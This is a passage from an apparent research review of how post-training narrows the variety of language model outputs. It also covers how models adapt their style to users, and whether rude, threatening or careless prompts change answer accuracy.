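Post-training is probably the main reason why instruction-tuned models fail to match a human sample that their base models can continue well. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from changed weights and how much from the chat format and added instruction, since the long ChatGPT prompt changed GPT-3.5-turbo's style substantially without any training. A good experiment would test each pair of models on both human openings and essay questions, give both versions the same instruction, and collect human answers to everything. It would also need a base model trained on text that contains no assistant output, and fewer such models are available every year.

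## How varied the answers to one prompt are

Matched comparisons use one continuation per text. When researchers instead give an instruction-tuned model the same prompt many times, its answers usually vary much less than people's do. The usual measures of variety mostly reflect differences in content, so it is harder to tell whether the model's answers also vary less in style.

### What counts as a different answer

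The simplest measure of variety is the number of distinct sequences of one to five words in a set of answers, corrected for length.

Embedding measures compare meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector e, and texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The variety of k answers is one minus their average cosine similarity:

$$D = 1-\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

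In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) instead count clusters of answers. They place two answers in different clusters only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, and they deliberately ignore differences in style, tone and length. They sort the answers with a classifier trained on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs. The classifier agreed with the researchers on 79% of test pairs according to the paper's main text, but 71% according to its appendix.

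The three replies about the high street all make the same objection, so by this definition they are nearly the same answer. Ten courteous replies with ten different objections would count as ten answers, so a model with only one style could get a perfect score. Comparing word sequences would rate the three replies as varied because they share few phrases, but it would also give a high score to ten paraphrases of one objection in the same courteous style.

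Embeddings may also miss much of style. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), a re-examination of earlier work, compared answers to unrelated prompts. Two answers had an average similarity of 0.111 if they came from the same model and 0.109 if they came from different models, so a model's habits had little effect on the measure. But the models may all have written in much the same style, and embeddings might still detect a larger change, such as from courtesy to insults.

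A direct test of style would score a hundred of a model's answers to one prompt on something like Biber's dimensions, then compare their spread with that of a hundred people's answers. The studies below don't do this, so their evidence about style is indirect.

### Summaries, cars and dice

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The summaries of a post had far fewer distinct word sequences and much more similar embeddings after reinforcement learning from human preferences than after supervised fine-tuning alone. A third measure, how often sentences contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference. Early tests on general instructions also showed no meaningful difference, perhaps because the measures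 suit short texts.

Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts. These were slightly more alike after reinforcement learning, as one would expect if the model had come to favour one style whatever the subject, but the effect was much smaller than for repeated summaries of one post. They then increased the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Variety fell further, although the tuned-policy formula implies that a larger penalty should preserve it.

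*NoveltyBench* tested 20 models on 1,100 prompts, most of them from real conversations with ChatGPT. In ten answers to the same prompt at temperature 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an average of 1.8 distinct ones, GPT-4o gave 2.9, and the small Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.7. Within a model family, larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones.

Much of the small model's variety was of little use. The benchmark's utility score is based on a rating of each answer from 1 to 10, with no credit for repeats and less weight for later answers. Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.8, compared with 3.3 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.4, slightly more than the 2.2 a model would get for giving one perfect answer ten times.

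Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts as a human baseline. They all came from one institution, so their answers probably varied less than the public's would, but still more than most of the models' did. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars. GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of its answers printed in the paper.

Human answers aren't evenly spread either. When asked to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, the eight people gave numbers that averaged about 15, while a fair die averages 10.5. A model that imitated people well would also average above 10.5.

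### Variety and quality

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the clustering method to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*. The base model gave 8.13 distinct answers out of ten, 3.15 times as many as the instruction-tuned model's 2.58. But a reward model scored the instruction-tuned answers at 7.62 for quality on average, 5.95 times as high as the base model's 1.28.

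Neither ratio should be taken too literally. If the quality scores use *NoveltyBench*'s scale, where the lowest score is 1, most of the base model's answers must have received a 1. Ten answers can easily fall into eight clusters even if all of them are useless. The reward model would also probably give a careless or rude reply a lower score, even if it read exactly like a real forum post.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined how much of the variety lost in post-training came from removing wrong answers. They measured variety among 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks as the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 went through post-training. For tasks with checkable answers, they also measured variety among the correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers.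 On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the lost variety there came from removing wrong code.

Story writing has no wrong answers, so the removal of errors cannot explain why the stories became more similar. Their embedding variety fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the version trained to reason before answering. Their wording became more varied, with the variety of word sequences rising from 0.23 to 0.80. A judge model rated the final model's stories above the base model's over 97% of the time. The rise in word variety may be partly an artefact, because Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0.6, and base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures.

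### Similarity between companies' models

Different models can give similar answers to the same prompt, which limits the variety people get from using several assistants. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, with 50 answers per request. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, with DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o among the most similar pairs at 0.81. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models from the Qwen family wrote word-for-word the same motto for a self-help page.

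Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data or contamination with other models' output as possible causes, but they couldn't check because developers keep the details private.

A similarity of 0.8 is less extreme than it looks beside the 0.1 to 0.2 scored by answers to unrelated requests, because two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format even when neither copies the other. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that addressed the same request with different ideas, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lower end of the range between models is thus about what two different ideas would produce. The answers still converge somewhat, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

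They also reanalysed the study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two visible groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In responses from 43 of the original models, 90% used a river, 3% used weaving, and the rest used many other images. The responses showed little diversity, although the models did produce some alternatives.

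Nobody knows how many people would also have chosen a river, which is a very old metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot study to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers from their paid participants.

### Why the answers narrow

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute the lack of variety to typicality bias, the tendency of people who rate answers to prefer familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that this preference persists when the answers are equally correct, and that collecting more ratings doesn't remove its effect.

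A small bias can matter a great deal. Suppose the reward for a reply is its quality u(y) plus a bonus α log π₀(y) for text that the starting model finds likely. The tuned-policy formula then gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

Only the first factor affects the choice between equally good replies. If α equals β, this factor squares their starting probabilities, as a sampling temperature of 0.5 would in a choice between them. The bias works like a lower temperature built into the model, so it makes rare styles rarer even if no rater objects to them.

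Typicality bias can't fully explain the narrowing, because much of it can happen before anyone rates anything. Karouzos and colleagues followed two versions of Olmo 3: "Think", which writes out its reasoning, and "Instruct", which answers directly. The table gives the change in embedding variety at each training stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
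|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Think lost most of its variety while training on 2.3 million sample answers, all written by two other models. Under the theory of prediction, this counts as success on a narrower collection of text, because a model that predicts those answers well should sound like the two models that wrote them. Typicality bias may still have contributed indirectly, through any ratings used to train those two models.

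The training objective may also reduce variety, since maximising reward concentrates probability on high-scoring answers, but the effect depends on what is rewarded. When the Olmo team applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, the model kept 93% of its variety on average. Those runs mostly rewarded mathematics, code and following instructions, and did not reward story writing. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models start out more varied than the target data, and that fine-tuning can correct both too much and too little variety.

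Developers and users may also want some narrowing. One person asked ten times for the best car would probably name the same car each time, as GPT-4o does. Comparing ten answers from one model with answers from eight people assumes that the model should represent a population. That assumption is fair for a base model, which learns from many writers, but an assistant with one character might reasonably behave like one person. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't establish how much variety users want. However, an assistant gives the same recommendation to millions of people, so its choice of car has more influence than one person's.

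Based on the Olmo results, the choice of sample answers is the best-supported cause, at least for that model family. Raters' taste probably contributes too, and removing bad answers accounts for a share that varies a lot between tasks.

### Attempts to recover variety

Changing how the model picks tokens has helped little. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which drops tokens that are much less likely than the top candidate. At a temperature of 2, 61% of pairs of answers still exceeded a similarity of 0.8. They think the solution must include training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one method's failure is weak evidence about the others, and that the human ratings collected by min-p's developers show no gain in diversity.

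The same objection applies to Karouzos and colleagues, who conclude that changes made when a model is used cannot solve the problem alone. They tested suppressing the model's written reasoning, which lowered accuracy and left variety almost unchanged. That is a good reason not to use this remedy, but it doesn't show that others would fail.

Models vary their answers more when asked for a different one in the same conversation. When Zhang, Diddee and colleagues did this, keeping each earlier answer in the conversation, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the variety of the eight people's answers. Paraphrasing the prompt, or telling the model to be a "producer of unique answers", helped only marginally.

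In verbalized sampling, the user asks a model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". A program then picks one joke according to the stated probabilities. Asking for a whole distribution is meant to bring out answers that a request for one joke would almost never produce.

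An independent test in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no advantage over asking for all the answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, the plain request covered about 92% of them with Llama 8B and 93% with GPT-4o when the models could list up to 100 answers. The original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 89% and 78%. Asking for a list may provide most of the benefit, though the test offers little evidence about jokes or stories.

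Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor. The most effective told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Within a model, effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary, rose from 17 to 29. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The researchers note that the gain might come from vocabulary and sentence structure alone. That would be the more interesting result for the study of style, though it would disappoint someone who wanted new ideas.

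Wang and colleagues combine a base model with its instruction-tuned version, using a simple rule to choose which one generates each word. One rule uses the base model when its most likely next word has a low probability, since several continuations are then plausible. The best rule improved a joint measure of variety and quality by 21.3% over the strongest alternative that needed no training. Some rules use the instruction-tuned model for punctuation or for function words such as "and" and "if", to keep the style coherent. Those features help distinguish one style from another, so such a rule might well recover varied content but keep the assistant's usual voice.

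### Gone or only rarer

A small sample can't show whether a style is rare or lost. In the earlier forum example, hostile replies made up about 0.3% of the output after moderate tuning. At that rate, it would take roughly 1,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing even one hostile reply. Finding none in fifty replies is compatible with a true share of almost 6%.

The remedies provide better evidence, and they suggest that, for content, most of the missing answers have become rarer rather than disappeared. A model that matches human variety when asked for another answer must have had those answers available, and the unusual metaphors for time appeared without any special prompt. Further training also recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety when the Olmo team built the Instruct version on top of the already narrowed Think version, using answers from a wider range of sources.

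In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions to train three models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism. The favoured side soon dominated the models' ordinary answers. At first the models could still take the other side when told to, but they became worse at it as training continued, even on topics the training questions didn't cover.

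In most of these failures, the models could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. Much less often, they identified it but refused to give it. Dierking and colleagues then trained the models only to match answers to views, which restored much of the lost ability and left the models' ordinary preferences mostly unchanged. Some models that had stopped choosing the opposing answer from a list could still argue for it in their own words, although this ability later declined too.

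These experiments concern values, and the models in them were trained more one-sidedly than an ordinary assistant. If styles behave similarly, a model trained hard enough to be courteous would first stop being rude by default, then become worse at being rude on request, and eventually have trouble telling a convincing insult from a weak one.

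## How a user's wording and examples change the style

Most of the sampling experiments kept the prompt fixed. Users can change it deliberately by naming a style, assigning a role, pasting in samples or writing the opening lines. Their own writing style also changes the prompt, even when they don't intend it to. In the Bayesian account of prediction, all of these are evidence about the style the user wants, but some are much stronger evidence than others.

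### Naming a style or assigning a role

Naming a style is the easiest method, but the names are vague. "Casual" covers both a lower-case forum post and a bank's friendly newsletter. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), a study of companion chatbots, used software to measure how often a user's last five messages contained pronouns, articles, prepositions and similar words. The software then turned these measurements into an instruction for the chatbot, such as "Adopt a casual, friendly, and social tone in your response". Because that instruction reduces the measurements to three adjectives, many users with quite different writing styles would presumably have got the same one.

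How well an instruction works also depends on what the model learned in training. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, for example, a prompt asking for respect made the model trained partly on 4chan much less toxic on one set of test prompts, but had no effect on the model trained only on C4 on the same set.

Giving a model a role also gives it a persona, which can change its grammar as well as its vocabulary. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) created 17 versions of GPT-4o whose system prompts differed only in an opening description of a "language persona". They had each persona talk to itself and counted how often it used each grammatical construction. They compared personas using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if both use every construction equally often. The most different pair scored 0.69.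 The measure's maximum is either 1 or about 0.69, depending on the base of the logarithm. A maximum of 1 is much more likely here, because otherwise the two personas would have shared no constructions at all. A score of 0.69 out of 1 is still a large difference for two versions of one model.

Kandra and colleagues wanted variety, so they did not need to check whether each persona's grammar matched that of real people. Results from Gude and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it would. The models they told to act as professional journalists wrote almost no short sentences, though the length limit in the prompt may partly explain this.

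Roles can affect content too. Andreas's "Professor Smith" prompt made a model's answers more truthful, but it also contained sample questions, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the professor's name. A user who assigns a role for its tone can probably expect some of the character's opinions and expertise as well.

### Supplying samples

Most people would struggle to describe their own style, but they can easily give a model a few of their emails as examples. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models imitate ordinary writers from such samples. It used texts by 400 people: 150 email writers from the Enron corpus, 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users and 50 journalists. GPT-4.1 summarised about 40,000 of these texts. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, then had to write the texts afresh in each author's style, using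 the summary and five other texts by that author, chosen at random. Four of the models also did the task from the summaries alone.

Wang and colleagues scored the imitations with classifiers trained on the imitated authors' real writing. One classifier ranked the possible authors of each text, and an imitation counted as a success if the right author ranked in the top five. The researchers also ran every text through the AI detector GPTZero. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the attribution rate for the authors' real texts as a ceiling.

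| Genre | Right author in top five, no samples | Five samples | Real texts | Judged human, no samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 88% | 92% | 95% | 0.4% | 20% |
| Email | 29% | 60% | 80% | 1.9% | 54% |
| Forum posts | 19% | 36% | 90% | 1.2% | 21% |
| Blogs | 20% | 44% | 96% | 0.8% | 19% |

The 92% for news is very weak evidence about style. Random guessing would put the right journalist in the top five 10% of the time, but Gemini reached 88% without seeing any of the journalist's writing, because the summary reveals the subject and journalists tend to cover different subjects. The gain from the samples is more informative. It was only four points for news but 31 for email, where the rate roughly doubled. Some of the email gain could come from copied sign-offs and colleagues' names, if the emails still contained them.

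Imitations of blogs and forum posts improved too, but stayed far below the ceiling. A second classifier, which predicted whether two texts had the same author, matched only 21% of Gemini's blog posts to the imitated author, even when Gemini had samples. It matched 86% of the emails Gemini wrote without samples, so its results on email are weak evidence of successful imitation.

The detector results vary widely between models. With five samples, GPTZero classified fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's blog posts as human, compared with 19% of Gemini's. Wang and colleagues suspect that the detector is better at recognising OpenAI's models. If so, the gap is due more to GPTZero than to the quality of the imitations.

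In a smaller test with three of the models, Wang and colleagues supplied two, four, six, eight or ten samples and found that adding more hardly changed any of their measures. Since five samples were clearly better than none, most of the benefit must come from the first two. A text in this collection averages over 300 words, so two of them already contain many cues, and a third by the same person mostly repeats them. These results fit two explanations. The models may have worked out the style but been unable to write in it, or they may have picked up only something general, such as "chatty blogger", and missed the habits that set one blogger apart from another.

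The choice of samples mattered more than the number. The table below shows the percentage of imitations that GPTZero classified as human in the smaller test. The last column is for five random samples plus the opening of the real text.

| Genre | Five random samples | Samples of similar length | Samples on the same topic | Random samples plus opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 8.5 | 5.7 | 10.3 | 15.5 |
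| Email | 36.8 | 23.7 | 39.7 | 46.5 |
| Forum posts | 10.9 | 51.5 | 12.6 | 22.1 |
| Blogs | 9.0 | 27.5 | 8.6 | 21.7 |

Samples of the right length made forum posts far more likely to pass as human. But they also lowered the success rate for matching posts to the right author from 72% to 57%, on a measure based on word classes and syntax.

Many retrieval systems automatically choose samples on the same topic, but doing this lowered the rate at which the right author ranked in the top five from 69% to 36% for email and from 44% to 22% for blogs. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on one topic show too little of an author's range. A user who wants help with a complaint to the landlord might therefore do better to paste in a mixture of old emails than five earlier complaints.

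The study used no human judges. A friend of the author might notice things that the classifiers miss, or not mind things that they count against a text. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so later ones may well do better.

### Starting the text for the model

Wang and colleagues also gave the model the opening of the real text, either the first 50 words or the first fifth, whichever was shorter. This raised the share judged human in all four genres, even though they scored only what the model had added. But the right author ranked in the top five less often for email (61%, down from 69%) and blogs (39%, down from 44%). The opening increased human-likeness the most for news and email, while samples of similar length worked better for forum posts and blogs, although Wang and colleagues single out the opening as the strongest boost.

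A 50-word opening is short compared with the 500 words used in the matched comparisons, where the best base models came much closer to the originals than assistants did. For users with access to a base model, a long opening is probably the most reliable way to get a natural style, but they give up control over content because the model can continue the text in any direction.

Samples and openings affect the model in similar ways, and a user can combine them. An opening has the advantage of being part of the text the user wants. The first two sentences of a new email share its mood, recipient and purpose, which five old emails may not.

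### Matching the user without being asked

People in conversation tend to pick up each other's words, sentence lengths and grammar, mostly without noticing. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested whether language models do the same. They took English dialogues from film scripts, interviews on the American radio network NPR, and everyday conversations written for language learners. From the sixth turn on, a model replaced one of the two speakers, so the researchers could compare each of its replies with what the original speaker had said at that point.

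They used four sizes of Gemma 3 and four of Llama 3, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. That makes 16 models, and 48 combinations of model and dialogue source. To measure how well a reply of b words matched a preceding turn of a words, they used

$$1-\frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

If the user writes 10 words, a reply of 12 words scores 0.91 for length matching and a reply of 30 words scores 0.5. The models matched the length of the previous turn significantly more closely than the human speakers did in 30 of the 48 combinations (62.5%), and reused significantly more of that turn's words in 38 (79.2%).

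The length result probably overstates what happens in a chat product, because Blevins and colleagues cut replies off at 40 tokens. Turns in the everyday conversations average 13 words, and the cutoff stopped any assistant that would normally have written four paragraphs from doing so. It affects the finding about reused words less, though short replies to questions tend to repeat some of the question's words anyway.

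Base models mostly converged more than instruction-tuned ones, especially in the Gemma family, but tuned models repeated more proper nouns from the previous turn. Blevins and colleagues suggest that base models learn to fit their input closely, while instruction tuning encourages models to add new information.

A model can also score well on such measures without adapting to anyone. The researchers used a standard word list called LIWC to count nine classes of function words, such as articles, conjunctions and quantifiers ("some", "many"). The largest base Llama appeared to converge strongly on quantifiers because it used few of them, whether or not the user had just used one. Only about 27% of the preceding turns contained a quantifier, so a model that avoids quantifiers will match most turns by default. By contrast, the largest tuned Gemma used more conjunctions than the human speaker in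 47% of its replies, which lowered its apparent convergence.

The way the models treated earlier turns is better evidence that they were really responding to the conversation. Human speakers resemble their own earlier turns more than the other person's, and the models followed much the same pattern on most measures. For example, a model that took over the customer's part in a shop dialogue wrote more like the customer than like the shop assistant. A model's style therefore responds to its own earlier replies as well as to the user's style, and the two may conflict.

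### Why tuned models share more grammar and copy less

In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) reanalysed the everyday conversations from this experiment and found that the instruction-tuned models had more in common with the user's turn than the base models did, which at first sight is the reverse of the original result.

The study covered only grammar. A parser broke each sentence into rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase" or "a noun phrase consists of an article and a noun". At each of 1,901 positions per model, Eberstadt checked which of the rules in the user's turn also occurred in the reply. For the smallest Llama, the base version reused 16% of them and the tuned version 26%. The tuned version reused more in all eight pairs of models. With the pairs pooled, the odds of reusing a given rule (the probability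 that the reply contains it divided by the probability that it doesn't) were 56% higher for tuned models.

Tuned models also use more grammar rules in each reply, which gives them more chances to match one of the user's by coincidence. When Eberstadt compared replies with the same number of different rules, the odds ratio fell to 0.60, so the tuned models reused the user's grammar less.

Both figures can be right, as an invented example with two sizes of reply shows.

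| Reply | Base: share of replies | Base: chance of reusing a rule | Tuned: share of replies | Tuned: chance of reusing a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 90% | 15% | 30% | 10% |
| Elaborate | 10% | 45% | 70% | 33% |
| All | 100% | 18% | 100% | 26% |

Within each kind of reply, reuse is more likely from the base model than from the tuned model, with an odds ratio of about 0.6 for tuned versus base in both. Across all replies, reuse is more likely from the tuned model, with an odds ratio of about 1.6, because it writes elaborate replies far more often and every kind of reuse is more common in those.

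Eberstadt's comparison with unrelated turns supports this explanation. Tuned replies shared more grammar than base replies even with a turn from an unrelated conversation, which can't be due to adaptation. The published coefficients imply that replacing the unrelated turn with the real one multiplied the odds of reuse by about 3.2 for base models and 2.4 for tuned ones. Some of the extra overlap with the real turn still comes from the shared topic, because two people discussing a hotel booking will ask similar kinds of questions.

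The odds ratio of 1.56 is more useful for describing the resemblance a reader notices between a user's message and the assistant's reply, because it reflects their total overlap. The odds ratio of 0.60 is better for judging how strongly the user's grammar influences the model's choices. It doesn't quite isolate that influence, because instruction tuning also changes how elaborate the replies are, and Eberstadt treats the figure as a description rather than an estimate of cause.

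The adjustment for size changes the comparison with people in the same way. Without it, all eight tuned models shared more grammar with the user than the original human speakers, while the base models were close to the human level. With it, every base model exceeded the human level, with roughly twice the odds of reuse, and three of the tuned models were indistinguishable from people. So Eberstadt's findings agree with those of Blevins and colleagues more than it first appears. Base models follow the user's style more closely, while tuned models use a fuller style of their own that happens to overlap with the user's.

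### Convergence over a whole conversation

The experiments on replaced turns can't show how style develops when both sides respond to each other. Kandra and colleagues paired each of their 17 GPT-4o personas with every other one to discuss the question "What makes a day a good day?" They discarded 12 conversations that got stuck in repetition, which left 124. They tested whether the constructions a persona used in the second half of a conversation were more likely to appear in its partner's first half than in the first half of an unrelated conversation.

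The odds were about 22% higher for the personas, and the same analysis of 650 human telephone conversations found an increase of about 26%. Nobody had told the personas to adapt, and the topic probably doesn't explain the result, because the comparison was with unrelated conversations on the same question.

Kandra and colleagues also followed one pair of personas through 506 conversations and found that their grammar became steadily more alike, with the largest change early on. This second result is weaker because both personas are GPT-4o, so they might have become more similar by drifting back to the model's default style. Pairing one persona with a fixed human script would show whether it was adapting to its partner or returning to that default.

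Real users differ from GPT-4o talking to itself. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed conversations between people and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4) in eight languages. For a feature such as negation, the study compares how often speaker B uses it after speaker A has just done so with how often B uses it in general:

$$P(\text{B uses it}\mid \text{A used it})-P(\text{B uses it})$$

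Suppose 60% of an assistant's replies contain a negation such as "not" or "never", and this share rises to 80% after a message that contains one. The score is then 0.2. The table gives the average scores in English, with two collections of human dialogue for comparison.

| Speaker | Function words | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| ChatGPT's users | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
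| People in technical support chats | 0.020–0.022 | 0.103–0.104 |

ChatGPT adapted to its users' wording about twice as much as they adapted to its wording for function words, and three times as much for nouns. It adapted more than its users did in all eight languages. The users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other.

The figure for nouns is weak evidence about style, because an essay requested on a dog will contain the word "dog" whatever its style. By Blevins's counts, messages in the ChatGPT collection are also about ten times as long on average as those in the support chats, so they have more room to repeat a noun. Function words are better evidence because they depend less on the subject. But a long question is more likely than a short one to contain any given kind of word and may also get a longer answer, which could produce some convergence without any imitation.

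Most of the model's adaptation to the user seems to happen at the start of a conversation. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) examined 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o and found that the model adapted strongly in its first reply and changed little afterwards. Users moved towards the model more gradually, and mainly in their use of personal pronouns. Blevins found no consistent trend over a conversation for either side, but measured how each reply responds to the message just before it. That measure can stay constant while the two styles slowly converge.

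Users may not adapt much to a chatbot's style in short tasks. In *Mind the Style* (2026), people did a navigation task with chatbots that wrote in different styles, and measures such as message length showed little sign that people adopted those styles.

Writing a question casually should therefore make the answer a little more casual, and the first message probably matters most. Pasting in samples has a much larger effect. The studies measure function words and grammar in averages over thousands of turns, and none shows that a user who leaves out capitals will get a reply without them.

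### Do rude prompts get worse answers?

A change in style could come with a change in accuracy. If a rude question makes the text more likely to have come from a quarrelsome forum, the model's answer might be as unreliable as answers on such forums often are. Researchers have mostly tested this with multiple-choice questions, which make accuracy easy to score but can't show a change in style, because the model replies with a single letter.

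Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, reported that rude prompts produced more accurate answers. They had ChatGPT write 50 questions on mathematics, science and history, along with the answer key, then put phrases of varying politeness before each question. A very polite version began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" GPT-4o answered 80.8% of the very polite versions correctly and 84.8% of the very rude ones, with the other tones in between.

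The difference of four percentage points amounts to two of the 50 questions. It was statistically significant because Dobariya and Kumar ran every version ten times and treated the runs as their sample. The repeated runs show that GPT-4o responds consistently to these 50 questions, but not that the effect would appear with 50 others.

When the same researchers repeated the test in February 2026, the effect disappeared. GPT-4o scored 82.2% on the very polite versions and 82.6% on the very rude ones. In *Mind Your Tone*, a longer paper with the same main title, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) also tested four models on 570 questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They added flattery and threats, such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the seven tones.

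| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |

Threats gave the best result for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the worst for both OpenAI models. The two larger models' scores hardly changed, while the two smallest models lost up to 11 points compared with the neutral version. The very rude prefix raised Flash Lite's score by 8 points on the original 50 questions but lowered it by 4 on the set of 570.

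Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone affects how much reasoning a model does before answering, though they call the idea speculative. They found that Flash Lite's response times varied by up to 40% between tones. A simpler possibility is that the extra text may have done some of the damage, whatever its tone. The neutral version had no prefix, while every other version added at least one sentence, and some of the flattering ones added three. A control prefix with an irrelevant remark about the weather would show how much of the damage is due to tone.

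Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, found that rude wording made models' answers slightly worse. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on very polite, neutral and very rude versions of 1,446 questions in six subjects. The largest effect was in philosophy, where GPT-4o mini and Llama did about 3 points worse on rude questions than on neutral ones. GPT-4o mini also did about 2 points worse on very polite philosophy questions.

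Cai and colleagues made 54 comparisons between tones across the six subjects. Four were significant at the 5% level, and one would expect two or three by chance. The differences were more consistent in direction than in size. Of the 36 comparisons involving rude prompts, 27 favoured the more polite wording and five favoured rudeness. Because the polite and neutral results were both compared with the same rude ones, these comparisons provide less evidence than 36 separate tests would. When the researchers pooled the subjects, most of the effects faded.

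An earlier study by Yin and colleagues found that rude prompts often lowered performance. Dobariya and Kumar point out that the results were much less clear for GPT-4, which scored 76.5% with the rudest prompts and 75.8% with the politest. Together, the experiments suggest that ordinary rudeness makes little difference to the accuracy of capable models. Small models can be more sensitive, but a user couldn't predict how without testing.

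These results don't show whether rudeness changes the style of an answer. A model could choose the same correct letter for a polite and a rude question but, if allowed to explain, respond warmly to one and curtly to the other. A study could separate the effects on accuracy and style by asking models the same questions in several tones and letting them write full answers. One set of raters would check the facts, and another would judge the style without seeing the questions.

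### Careless prompts and buggy code

The best-known evidence that careless input leads to careless output comes from code. In 2021, OpenAI reported that Codex, an early code-writing model, produced worse programs when the prompt contained examples with subtle bugs than when it contained correct ones. The gap remained when the prompt also asked for correct code, and it grew with model size.

One would expect this of a good predictor, because bugs cluster in files by careless programmers. A buggy opening therefore makes a buggy continuation more likely, and a better predictor detects this pattern more accurately. Codex could have written better code, but it lost accuracy because it successfully imitated the kind of author the prompt implied. This makes style and accuracy harder to separate here than with rude questions.

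It isn't clear how far the result applies to current assistants. Post-training rewards them for correct answers, and many questions from real users contain typing errors, so assistants have probably been trained extensively to answer careless questions well. A buggy example in a Codex prompt is also part of the file the model is continuing, so it is evidence about that file's author, whereas a badly typed question comes from the other party in the conversation. Since the models in the experiment by Blevins and colleagues kept the two speakers' styles partly separate, an assistant could treat "wat is the captial of peru" as evidence about the user and still answer like a careful writer.

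If that is right, carelessness should do more harm in samples and openings than in questions. Someone who pastes in five hasty reports to show which headings to use may get a sixth with the same gaps in its reasoning. Careless questions can also cause errors, though these have nothing to do with style. If a hurried user leaves out a "not" or mistypes a dose, the model answers a different question.

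## Tests with hostile, unskilled and critical writing

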